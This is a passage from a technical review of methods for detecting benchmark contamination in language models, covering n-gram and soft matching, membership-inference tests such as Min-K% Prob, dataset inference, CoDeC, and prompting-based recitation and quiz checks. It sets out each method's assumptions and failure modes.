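The longest match outperformed the other methods mainly on mathematics, programming and MMLU, where stock phrases particularly interfere with those methods. No method found a significant gain on the remaining three benchmarks, although the rules flagged up to about half of the items in two of them.

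These cut-offs are far below those developers had used. An MMLU item counted as contaminated for the 65-billion-parameter Llama if its longest match covered more than 8% of its tokens, whereas Google had required 70% for PaLM and Meta 80% for its "dirty" group. The best cut-off varied much more between benchmarks (a standard deviation of 0.1) than between models on the same benchmark (about 0.02). Singh and colleagues still recommend choosing it separately for each model, because larger models sometimes seemed to benefit from weak matches that did not help smaller ones.

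Their example is a GSM8K question about assembling 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, for which the closest training text reads "84 cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models answered it correctly and the two smaller ones did not. The researchers think such a match is unlikely to be a false positive. But larger models solve more problems anyway, and we can't tell from one question whether the shared phrase helped.

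The value of n also mattered. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, n-gram matching found at least one match for 33.8% of the items when n was 10 and for 67.9% when n was 8. The extra items raised the estimated gain for the largest Llama model, so Singh and colleagues regard them as contamination that the longer runs had missed. They saw the same pattern on nearly all benchmarks. Ignoring phrases that occur only once in the training text also missed items that seemed to give the model an advantage. Allowing up to five mismatches changed the scores of individual items but barely changed their ranking (rank correlations of at least 0.978), so evenly edited copies like the second ferry example may be rare.

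With the best settings, the rules flagged on average more than half of the items in eight of the 13 benchmarks for the Llama training text. The estimated gain for the 65-billion-parameter model was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 18 points on HumanEval, and at least 10 points on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the Pythia models, the gains were roughly 2 to 8 points. Developers had usually reported much smaller effects, such as Meta's figures of about one to three points for Llama 2 on HellaSwag and MMLU. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because their rules missed too much.

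### Easy items and convenient cut-offs

That conclusion depends on the flagged and clean items being equally difficult, which is doubtful. Questions about common topics in ordinary wording are more likely to share phrases with the web, and they may also be easier. The palindromes in the GPT-3 analysis are an extreme case. Removing them leaves harder puzzles, so the score falls even though the model had not memorised anything.

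GPT-3's score on PIQA fell by 3 points when OpenAI removed the flagged items, which made up 29% of the test. To check whether memorisation explained the drop, OpenAI looked at a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, and found a similar fall. It therefore suspected that the flagged items were just easier, perhaps because the people who wrote them had copied from web pages. It couldn't prove this, and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

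The same check makes some of the later results less certain. On PIQA, HellaSwag and TriviaQA, Singh and colleagues found that smaller Llama models gained more from the flagged items than larger ones did. They suggest that the larger models already scored so well that contamination could add little. The flagged items may instead have been easier for all the models. On GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MMLU, the larger models gained more, which fits memorisation better. But larger models could also be better at answering easy items, so this isn't decisive either.

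Singh and colleagues acknowledge that someone who tried enough rules could end up with one that flags easy items, and they describe all their results as correlational. Their method also treats a match as a false positive if the training text contains the item but the model gains nothing from it. This makes sense for someone who wants to correct a score, but not for someone who wants to know what was in the data. If a rule flags almost all of a benchmark, too few clean items remain for a comparison.

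Choosing the cut-off by the size of the gain creates a separate bias. Suppose exposure has no effect and a researcher tries 20 independent cut-offs. Each has about a 2.3% chance of producing a gain more than two standard errors above zero, so the chance that at least one does is about 37%. Real cut-offs flag mostly the same items, so the risk is smaller, but it rises if the researcher also chooses between methods and values of n.

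The formula for the margin of error partly compensates, because it makes the margin too wide. The clean items are part of the benchmark, but Singh and colleagues divide the spread of scores by the square root of the number of clean items, as if these were a separate sample. Chance differences between the clean score and the full score are therefore smaller than the formula implies (by about 30% if half of the items are clean). The strongest results can remain significant after a fair amount of selection. On Big Bench Hard, the gain for the longest match averaged 12.1 standard errors. The averages were lower on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (3.4, 3.0 and 2.3), the three benchmarks where only the longest match found anything, and they cover only the models with a significant gain. A better test would choose the cut-off on one half of each benchmark and measure the gain on the other.

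The most convincing test would be to remove the matching documents and retrain the model. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They had found that a model scored higher on a group of benchmarks when they trained it on documents whose word frequencies resembled those of the benchmarks, and they wanted to know whether leaked test items explained the improvement. Dropping the flagged test items changed the improvement by at most 0.05 points. For one model, they also removed the flagged documents, selected the training data again and retrained, and the improvement fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points.

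The low-compute check, which compared flagged and clean items within a benchmark, suggested that contamination had almost no effect, while the retraining results were consistent with a small one. The difference may be noise, since the retraining comparison used a single random seed and results varied by a few tenths of a point between seeds. But it is also what one would expect if documents that share text with one test item help with other items too, an effect the first check can't detect.

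### Four different rules in 2026

Researchers have not settled on a rule since then. Kim and colleagues kept the GPT-3 approach and looked for a single shared run of 13 words. In *L20-Edu-135M*, a study of training a small model on one graphics processor, Li (2026) used a shared 13-gram only to find candidates. Li then compared the texts by their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appear in both texts in the same order but not necessarily side by side. Training examples with a ratio of 0.60 or higher were removed, which eliminated 23 examples from a mixture of about three billion tokens.

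*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks whether AI agents that choose training data have included test items. Its program looks for exact copies of a question with its answer, and for near-copies whose 8-grams are at least 80% similar. It blocks a dataset if the rate for any benchmark reaches 10% for exact copies or 20% for near-copies. Rates below 5% for exact copies and 10% for near-copies count as "clean", so a "clean" dataset can still contain some copied test items. The fourth rule, from *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), requires matches for at least 80% of an item's 10-token runs, but accepts similar words as well as identical ones.

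None of the four rules would flag the ferry question with its two borrowed sentences. They would give different results for other items, so a reader who sees only an overlap rate can't tell how much of it is due to the choice of rule.

Published figures for PIQA vary widely. OpenAI flagged 29% of its items in 2020, and Singh and colleagues, using 8-grams, found some match for 67.9%. Kim and colleagues found 13-word matches for at most 0.12% in any of four collections of web text, but they searched samples of up to a million documents, which would miss copies elsewhere in the collections. The figures therefore depend on how much text is searched as well as on the matching rule. They also depend on whether matches are measured in words or tokens, since many words consist of more than one token and a run of 13 words is usually longer than 13 tokens.

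Kim and colleagues also encountered the old problem of shared passages. Their highest rate was 11.25%, for BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a given passage. The test supplies the passage anyway, and a match on the passage alone doesn't reveal whether the answer is yes or no.

### Searching for similar words

Yoneda and colleagues built a program that compares words by their embeddings, so it can find matching passages even when some words differ. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens of web text, usually in less than 0.3 seconds.

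To search for "olympics gold medal", the program first lists the words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the training text. It extends each of them with words similar to "gold" and discards the two-word phrases that don't occur in the text. Then it does the same for "medal". Most combinations of words never occur in the text, so discarding them at each step keeps the number of candidates from growing too large.

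The similarity of two phrases depends mainly on their worst-matching pair of words. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of about 0.62, where 1 means identical. Yoneda and colleagues counted 0.6 or higher as a match when searching for contamination, so these two phrases would match. The program also allows extra or missing words, with a small penalty for words like "the" and a larger one for words that carry more information.

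Yoneda and colleagues searched the training text for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. With exact matching, 338 questions (13.2%) reached the 80% mark. Soft matching added 36 more. The researchers checked these 36 by hand and judged that 29 were real contamination. In 18 cases the training text had the same content in slightly different words, and in 11 it had the same problem with different numbers. For example, a MATH problem gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. A training document contains the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

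The dispute over whether to count those 11 is the same as the one over the ferry and the bookshop. The researchers' distinction between real and false matches is also sometimes hard to follow. They counted "What is 123 / 8?" as contaminated because of a page about 163/4, but rejected a match between two questions that ask for the greatest common divisor of different pairs of numbers. They also accepted a match between an MMLU question on the ethics of archaeology and a text about Kennewick Man, an ancient skeleton, although the matching words are little more than the name of a law.

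Several of the 18 reworded cases differ from the test question only by a comma or another punctuation mark. A search that strips punctuation first, as OpenAI's did for GPT-3 and GPT-4, would have found those without having to match similar words. The researchers checked only the 36 additional questions by hand, so the share of real contamination among them (81%) can't be used to estimate false positives among the 338 exact matches.

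Soft matching increased the number of flagged questions by only about a tenth, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for three-quarters of the CodeForces problems. The two studies used different benchmarks and training texts, and they also looked for different kinds of similarity. Yoneda and colleagues compare texts word by word and in order, and their program can't match "U.S." with "United States". It would probably miss a thorough rewording, such as the question about the boat that takes 240 people daily in July.

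Comparing the meaning of whole passages could find such rewordings, but it makes deciding what to count even harder. Singh and colleagues tried this in a small pilot study and found that it missed too many of the texts it should have found. They also point out that searching by meaning would make it hard to tell leaked factual questions from pages that simply state the fact, like the history books mentioned earlier.

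## Inferring exposure from the model's token probabilities

When the training text is secret, outsiders who can run the model can still apply membership tests, which researchers first developed to study privacy. Some check whether a single item was in the training text, and others check a whole benchmark at once.

### Tests of a single item

The simplest membership test computes the model's loss on an item and labels the item "seen" if the loss falls below a cut-off. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Dataset Inference* that this test flags many simple, predictable sentences that never occurred in the training data. Because the ferry question uses everyday words, the test would be more likely to flag it than a question about Byzantine coinage, even if the model had seen neither.

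Several methods try to correct for how easy a text is to predict. One compares the model's loss on the text with how far a standard compression program can shrink it. Another compares the model's loss with that of a second model that has not seen the text. A third replaces a few words with synonyms and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the original wording than to the altered one.

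The best-known correction is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, based on a simple idea. An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and a seen text contains fewer of them. The method therefore ignores the easy tokens and averages the log-probabilities of the hardest ones:

Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × sum of log p(token | preceding tokens), taken over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability

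E is the number of tokens in that hardest group. A value closer to zero is more suspicious. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on one Llama model and settled on 20. For a text of ten tokens, this means averaging over the two hardest:

| | Eight easier tokens | Two hardest tokens | Loss | Min-K% Prob (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.9 each | 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.84 | −3.80 |
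| Text B | 0.4 each | 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.01 | −1.41 |

Text A looks more likely to have been in the training data if we compare loss, because the model predicts it better overall. Min-K% Prob points to text B instead, because text B contains no words to which the model assigns a very low probability.

This only partly solves the problem. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen texts as training data when they are made up of common words. The model gives even the least likely tokens in such a text fairly high probabilities.

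Shi and colleagues did not give a general cut-off for calling a text "seen". They measured performance by AUROC, which doesn't require one. A cut-off that suits one model may not suit a larger one that predicts all text better.

They did choose a cut-off for one investigation, into whether GPT-3's training data included copyrighted books. They picked the value that best distinguished excerpts of 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorised from excerpts of 50 books first published in 2023. With this cut-off, they flagged more than half of the excerpts from nearly 90 of 100 other books. But memorised books are likely to be famous, and these were all older than the comparison books, so the cut-off may partly separate famous books from obscure ones, or old books from new ones.

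### Old articles and new articles

The same weakness affects WikiMIA, the test set that Shi and colleagues built to compare detectors. It contains 394 Wikipedia articles about events from 2023 onwards, which are too recent to be in the training data of the models they studied, and 394 articles from before 2017, which probably are in it. Min-K% Prob averaged an AUROC of 72% across five models, compared with 67% for the plain loss.

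But every "unseen" article is also recent. It mentions people and events that are absent from an older model's training data, so the model will assign it a low probability even if that data included none of the old articles.

Maini and colleagues showed this with the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. The Pile comes with a matching set of texts that the models never saw. When they compared seen and unseen Wikipedia articles from the same period, Min-K% Prob had an AUROC close to 50%. They then replaced the old articles in WikiMIA with old articles that the models had not seen. Because the models had seen neither the old nor the new articles, a real membership test should have scored 50%. Min-K% Prob still scored about 70%, so it was distinguishing old articles from new ones.

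*Excess Separability* (2026) describes an experiment by Das and colleagues in which a classifier achieved a high AUROC on date-split test sets using only the texts, without access to the model.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several membership tests on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. The tests barely outperformed guessing in most settings. They give two reasons. The models had gone through a huge amount of text only about once, so each passage had little effect on them. Seen and unseen text are also hard to separate, because an "unseen" article can share long passages with a seen one.

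Researchers still use date-split test sets. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes another detector, uses WikiMIA as one of its two test sets.

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment without this flaw. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on text containing 200 items from each of four benchmarks, and held out another 200 from each for comparison. Min-K% Prob had an average AUROC of 86%, and the plain loss did almost as well, at 84%.

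The conditions made detection easier, though. The extra training covered only 27 million tokens, whereas pre-training covers trillions, and the items came at the very end of training. The learning rate was also high, so each training step changed the parameters a lot. Reducing it to a tenth cut the AUROC from 91% to 64% on BoolQ, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions. So these tests can work on single items when the exposure is recent and strong, which is more typical of fine-tuning than of pre-training.

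### Eight assumptions

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers and sorted the assumptions behind the detection methods into eight kinds. Three are that a model gives a text it has seen a higher probability than it gives unseen texts, than it gives a slightly altered copy of that text, or than another model gives the same text. The other five are that a model that has seen a text can recite it, can fill in its missing details, continues it with less variation, can reproduce parts of a dataset when given the dataset's name, or does worse on altered versions of the questions.

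The researchers tested three of these: higher probability, recitation (measured token by token) and reduced variation. To keep the groups comparable, they took up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen passages from the same dataset. On pre-training data, the results were close to chance. The average AUROC ranged from 49.0% to 51.8% across nine parts of the Pile for Pythia 6.9B, and from 49.0% to 53.3% across nine collections of mathematical code for OLMo 2 7B.

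Results on fine-tuning data varied much more. For one medical model, the loss on the first 200 tokens separated seen from unseen passages with an AUROC of 99.4% on one dataset and 58.9% on another.

Fu and colleagues also compared seen passages from one part of the Pile with unseen passages from a different part. The AUROC was high when the seen passages came from the more predictable part and low when they came from the less predictable one. WikiMIA has the same problem, except that its seen and unseen passages differ in date rather than subject matter. From their own tests and earlier studies, they conclude that six of the eight assumptions can fail, and that the other two are hard to check because they apply only in special circumstances.

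### Pooling the evidence from many items

A detector with an AUROC of 55% gives almost no evidence of whether the model has seen a particular item. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the average scores of 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen items would differ by about four standard errors, which is strong evidence that the groups differ. Many researchers have therefore turned from testing single items to testing whole datasets.

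Pooling also magnifies differences unrelated to training, such as slightly longer sentences in one group. Detecting contamination therefore depends on knowing what probabilities a model would assign to the benchmark if it had not been trained on it. The main methods estimate these probabilities in different ways.

### The order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled copies. If the published order is arbitrary, a model trained on the file in that order may assign it a higher probability than the shuffled copies, whereas a model that has not seen the file would do so only by chance.

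In the basic version of the test, the auditor joins the items in their published order, computes the log-probability of the whole text, and repeats this for m random orders. The p-value is

p = (number of random orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 random orders, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so very strong evidence would require an impractical amount of computing. The main version therefore cuts the benchmark into blocks of neighbouring items, typically 50 blocks, and shuffles the items within each. For every block the auditor computes

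d = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

If the model was not exposed to the benchmark, d should average zero. A t-test gives the p-value for the hypothesis that the published order has no advantage.

This method needs no reference set, and its false positive rate is mathematically guaranteed. With a cut-off of 0.05, it will flag only about 5% of clean benchmarks, as long as their order is arbitrary. There is no similar guarantee that it will detect contaminated benchmarks.

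To see how much contamination the test would miss, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text containing ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in a billion. It missed all three that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. Schaeffer and colleagues found a clear trace of a single copy in their small models, but they could compare those models with uncontaminated ones.

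Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The strongest evidence was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They call this result borderline because running about 30 tests will occasionally produce a small p-value by chance.

On MMLU, the test flagged 14 of the 57 subject files in models that could not have seen them, so the order of the questions in those files was probably not arbitrary. The researchers excluded these files and found mild signs of contamination in the rest for Llama 2 and Mistral. They did not regard this as proof, because they had used a rule of thumb to choose which files to exclude.

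*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, got a different result with the same test. Even with a strict p-value cut-off of 0.001, the test indicated contamination in every model except the base version of Google's Gemma. The flagged benchmarks included XQuAD, which asks several questions about each passage. If the file lists those questions together, a model will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if it was never trained on the file, because a passage is easier to predict when it has just appeared. The p-value alone can't show whether the result came from this grouping or from contamination.

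The test also detects only exposure to the items in their published order, so it cannot rule out contamination through paraphrases, source documents or scattered copies of individual questions.

### Comparing the benchmark with unseen text

Maini and colleagues proposed LLM Dataset Inference with copyright disputes in mind. The method compares the suspect text with a reference set that the model has definitely not seen. A novelist could supply the published book as the suspect text and unpublished drafts as the reference set. For a benchmark, the reference set would be unreleased items that the same people wrote in the same way.

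The auditor splits both sets into two parts, A and B, and takes 52 measurements of each item in part A, including the loss and several versions of Min-K% Prob. No single measurement works on every kind of text, so the auditor fits a formula that weights them to separate the suspect items (labelled 0) from the reference items (labelled 1). The auditor then applies this formula to part B and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect items score lower on average. Maini and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.1 as a sign of training.

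On the largest Pythia model, the method detected the training text in all 20 parts of the Pile. It gave no false positives when neither of the sets being compared was in the training data. About 100 passages were enough for more than half of the parts, and 1,000 were enough for all of them.

The method requires the two sets to be alike in every respect except exposure. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) showed how hard that is to achieve. Zhao and colleagues collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, divided them at random, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450. They applied the method to posts the model had not seen, with other unseen posts as the reference set. In all five versions of the experiment, the method wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the tested posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

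The two groups of posts were so similar that a classifier trained to tell them apart reached an AUROC of only 52% to 59%. But the researchers took five to 25 passages from each post, and passages from the same post share a topic. Treating them as independent evidence makes chance differences in topic between the two groups look significant. Benchmarks with many questions about the same passage could cause the same problem.

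### Writing the reference set afterwards

Zhao and colleagues' solution, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, is to generate the reference set with a language model. They cut the suspect documents into short snippets, shuffle them, and fine-tune the model on some of them to imitate their style. They then split each remaining snippet into a beginning and an ending, and have the model write a new ending for each beginning. The real endings become the suspect set, and the model's endings become the reference set.

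Simpler approaches, such as asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the texts, failed. A classifier could recognise the paraphrases with an AUROC of 99%, partly because GPT-4 overused words like "remarkable" and "moreover". With the fine-tuned imitator, the AUROC fell to 52.2%.

Even a small difference between the real and artificial endings could cause a false accusation, so the method has a second stage. The auditor trains two classifiers to distinguish real from artificial endings, one using only the text and the other also using membership measurements from the suspect model. If the model has not seen the real endings, those measurements should not improve the second classifier. A t-test checks whether they do, again giving a p-value. The key assumption is that the artificial endings imitate the real ones well enough for a faint trace of training to stand out from the remaining differences in style.

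With a cut-off of 0.05, the method gave the right answer for the blog posts and for both seen and unseen text from 16 parts of the Pile. But four of the 16 unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false alarms at the 0.1 cut-off that Maini and colleagues used.

### Checking whether examples help

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which needs no reference set. Language models usually predict a text better when the prompt includes a similar one, because the example reveals the format, vocabulary and style. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, so the example helps less and may even interfere with what the model has memorised.

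For each item x, the auditor computes the average log-probability of its tokens, puts another randomly chosen item from the benchmark in front of it, and computes the average again:

Δ(x) = average log-probability with the example − average log-probability without it

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. If an example makes 860 of 1,000 items less probable, the score is 86%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Unseen datasets usually score below 20%, but very varied ones can reach 60%, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark.

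In tests on 13 models with public training data, CoDeC separated datasets that the models had trained on from datasets published later with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob and 75.7% for the plain loss. These scores are for classifying whole datasets, not single items.

The unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones and often of a different kind (recent benchmarks against sections of a web archive, for instance), so this comparison resembles WikiMIA. A second experiment is more convincing. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on various datasets, the score for the dataset used rose above 90% each time, and that rise must have come from the training.

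### Three methods on real benchmarks

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC under conditions closer to a real audit. It used datasets about the size of a benchmark and 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Pythia, OLMo 2 (which is fully documented), and specialised medical and Polish-language models. In most cases, the method had to judge whether the model had seen the part of a dataset meant for training, and whether it had seen the part held back for testing. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

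The table breaks this down and adds a comparison: the number of correct results from always answering "not trained".

| Correct results | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Medical models | Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 | 47 of 66 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | | | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 | 35 of 66 | 71 of 144 |
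| Always "not trained" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 28 | 51 of 66 | 96 of 144 |

The three methods together were right in 60% of the 335 cases. Always answering "not trained" would have been right in 220 of them (66%), though it would never detect contamination. The 60% figure counts CoDeC's scores between 60% and 80% as wrong, although they mean "uncertain". Even so, 60% is a poor result when most of the cases are clean.

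LLM Dataset Inference did well on Pythia, where seen and unseen text came from the same source. On OLMo 2, it flagged the training splits of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP as training data for all three model sizes. Of these, OLMo 2 had trained only on the GSM8K split, so six of the nine results were false positives. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the method picked up a difference in difficulty or style between the training and test splits. If so, the three correct results on GSM8K are not good evidence that the method works, because it might have flagged that split even if OLMo 2 had not trained on it.

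In five Polish base models, the method flagged a dataset from a late training stage that the models had not yet gone through, with p-values that round to 0.00. It also failed to detect that all seven medical models had been trained on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions.

Some of these errors may come from how the researchers ran the method. They used the same small set of measurements as for Post-Hoc inference instead of the original 52, and they did not adjust the settings for each task. This might explain why the method missed the Common Crawl part of the Pile, which Maini and colleagues had detected. It would less easily explain the false alarms, because a better set of measurements would not make two different splits alike.

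Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed for a different reason, which was that 2,000 texts were too few to train a good imitator. A classifier could tell real endings from artificial ones with an AUROC of 79% to 90%, and the differences between the endings hid any trace of training. On Pythia, the method detected none of the 16 cases of real exposure and raised four false alarms.

The researchers then repeated the test with artificial text that Zhao and colleagues had released, generated by an imitator trained on nearly all of each part of the Pile. Correct results rose from 12 to 23 of 32. The false alarms disappeared, but the method still missed nine of the 16 exposures. So the method can work with enough data, but a benchmark such as GSM8K has only a few thousand questions for an imitator to learn from. The GSM8K test split was too small to try at all.

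### How CoDeC can score 99.9% and still fail

CoDeC's results look contradictory. The original study reported a nearly perfect AUROC, but Zarzecki and colleagues found that CoDeC gave almost the same score to text that Pythia had trained on and to held-out text from the same source. For the Common Crawl part of the Pile, seen text scored 86% to 88% and unseen text 84% to 86%. For Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, unseen text scored slightly higher than seen text.

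Both results make sense if CoDeC measures familiarity with a kind of text. A model trained on thousands of parliamentary speeches doesn't need an example to predict another one well, even if that speech wasn't in its training data. Familiarity was enough to separate the seen and unseen datasets in the original study because they contained different kinds of text, but it can't separate two samples of the same kind.

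Zawalski and colleagues themselves found evidence for this explanation. After they fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. When they followed OLMo 7B through its training, the scores had nearly reached their final values after about 2% of the training steps. By then the model could have processed only a small part of its training text, so the scores can't have depended on memorising most of it. The researchers therefore say that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data.

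This is a serious limitation for benchmarks that come with a training split. Developers may openly train on that split, as OLMo 2's developers did with GSM8K. A high CoDeC score on the test questions could then mean that the model was trained on them, or only on similar questions from the training split.

Zarzecki and colleagues think CoDeC is still useful for comparing many models on one benchmark. In their comparison of commercial developers' open models, Google's Gemma 3 generally had lower scores than Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, and it was the only one that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on the GSM8K training split. They infer that Google probably did not train it on that split. Nobody outside Google can check this inference, and it is weak because LLM Dataset Inference often missed real exposure in the medical models.

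### Paraphrases and reinforcement learning

Most of these methods look for signs that the model has seen a test item's exact wording. In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could pick out problems that a model had seen in rewritten form. They had GPT-4o rewrite problems from two difficult benchmarks by changing the names, setting, numbers or order of presentation, and fine-tuned Qwen models on the results.

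On Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems, the plain loss had an AUROC of 56% to 65%, and Min-K% Prob had one of 51% to 58%. On SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, the loss scored 33% to 41%, well below chance (50%), so the "seen" and "clean" problems may have differed in some other way, such as difficulty. Running the detectors on the models before fine-tuning would show whether the two sets differed in this way.

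The researchers' own method, DVD, generates 50 answers to each problem with some randomness. For each answer, it adds up the log-probabilities of the 20 least probable tokens and divides by the answer's length, then measures how much this number varies across the 50 answers. The idea is that a contaminated model sometimes follows a memorised solution and sometimes departs from it, so its answers vary more. DVD's AUROC was between 67% and 77%, clearly better than the older methods but far too low to show whether a model has seen a particular item. If the two groups of problems did differ from the start, that could have affected DVD's results too.

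The loss and Min-K% Prob can detect exposure only if training has raised the probability of the benchmark text itself. Reinforcement learning rewards solutions that the model generates, so it can train a model on a benchmark's problems without making the reference solutions more probable. Later training can also erase the traces of earlier exposure.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, look for a different trace. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's solutions to a problem down to one well-rewarded approach. Their method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can leave that approach when asked. It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

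H = −sum of p × log p over all possible next tokens

If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.69.

The auditor has the model solve the problem, always taking the most probable token, and records the entropy at every step. The auditor then shows the model its own solution, asks for a different one, and records the entropy again. The suspicion score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences multiplied by the ratio of the shorter answer's length to the longer one's. If the similarity is 0.9 and the answers are 400 and 500 tokens long, the score is 0.72. A high score means the second attempt closely resembled the first.

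To test this, Tao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on half of the problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, along with a large set of other mathematics problems. They also used two sets of artificial logic puzzles that could not have been in the models' pre-training data. The older detectors performed close to chance, and Self-Critique improved the AUROC by up to 30%.

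The AIME results are less certain than they appear because each year has only 30 problems, 15 seen and 15 unseen. With groups that small, the AUROC of a detector no better than chance has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

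## Asking the model to recite or recognise the test

An auditor who can see only a model's written answers can ask the model to complete or recognise a test item, or ask it the same question many times and compare the answers.

### Completing an item from its first half

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, give the model the beginning of an item and ask for the rest, using two prompts. The guided prompt names the dataset and the split (training or test) and asks for the exact ending. The general prompt doesn't name the dataset and asks only for a suitable ending. Their example comes from WNLI, where the task is to judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first. The first part of the item describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top." With the guided prompt, GPT-4 reproduced the second sentence exactly: "The cat waited at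 the top." With the general prompt, it wrote a longer sentence.

Golchin and Surdeanu try this on ten items from a split and propose two rules for judging the whole split. Under the overlap rule, the split counts as contaminated if the guided completions resemble the real endings significantly more than the general ones do. Under the match rule, GPT-4 compares only the guided completions with the real endings, and the split counts as contaminated if there is at least one exact match or two near-exact matches.

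A better result with the guided prompt may have causes other than contamination. "Time Travel in LLMs" argues that only contamination can explain it, because the dataset's name is the only difference between the prompts. But the guided prompt also asks for an exact copy, and the name itself is informative. A model that has read a description of WNLI may know that the second sentence usually repeats part of the first with the pronoun replaced, which is enough to produce "The cat waited at the top." For GPT-3.5, the overlap rule based on shared word sequences agreed with two human experts on only seven of 14 splits, and it flagged six splits that the experts considered clean.

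The match rule agreed with the experts on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 for GPT-3.5, but the experts were applying the same rule to the model's completions. Their agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognise a near-copy, but it doesn't show that the splits were in the training data. A better test fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that had seemed clean, after which the model completed at least one item from each dataset exactly.

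Short items can still cause false alarms. If a model that has never seen the test has a 5% chance of guessing each ending exactly, it will get at least one of ten right about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

### Picking out the original

In *Data Contamination Quiz* (2025), Golchin and Surdeanu turn the task into a multiple-choice question. The options are the original item, three copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these". They estimate contamination as the share of items, usually out of 100, for which the model picks the original.

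Models tend to favour certain positions, so the auditor first gives them a quiz that contains only reworded copies. On the training split of AG News, a set of news stories, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. The auditor then puts the originals in each neglected position in turn. GPT-4 picked 88% of them in position B, 80% in C and 75% in D. The highest figure becomes the upper estimate. The lower estimate corrects it for chance:

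lower estimate = (share choosing that position with the original there − share choosing it without) / (1 − share choosing it without)

For a set of film reviews, GPT-3.5 chose position C 16% of the time when that position held a reworded copy and 55% of the time when it held the original. The lower estimate of contamination is therefore (0.55 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 46%.

This correction accounts for a model's preference for certain answer positions, but not for certain wordings. A quiz on the ferry question might offer "A ferry carries 240 passengers a day in summer" alongside "A ferry conveys 240 travellers each day in summertime". A model that has never seen the question could choose the first version because it sounds more natural. The preliminary quiz can't reveal this problem because it doesn't include the original wording.

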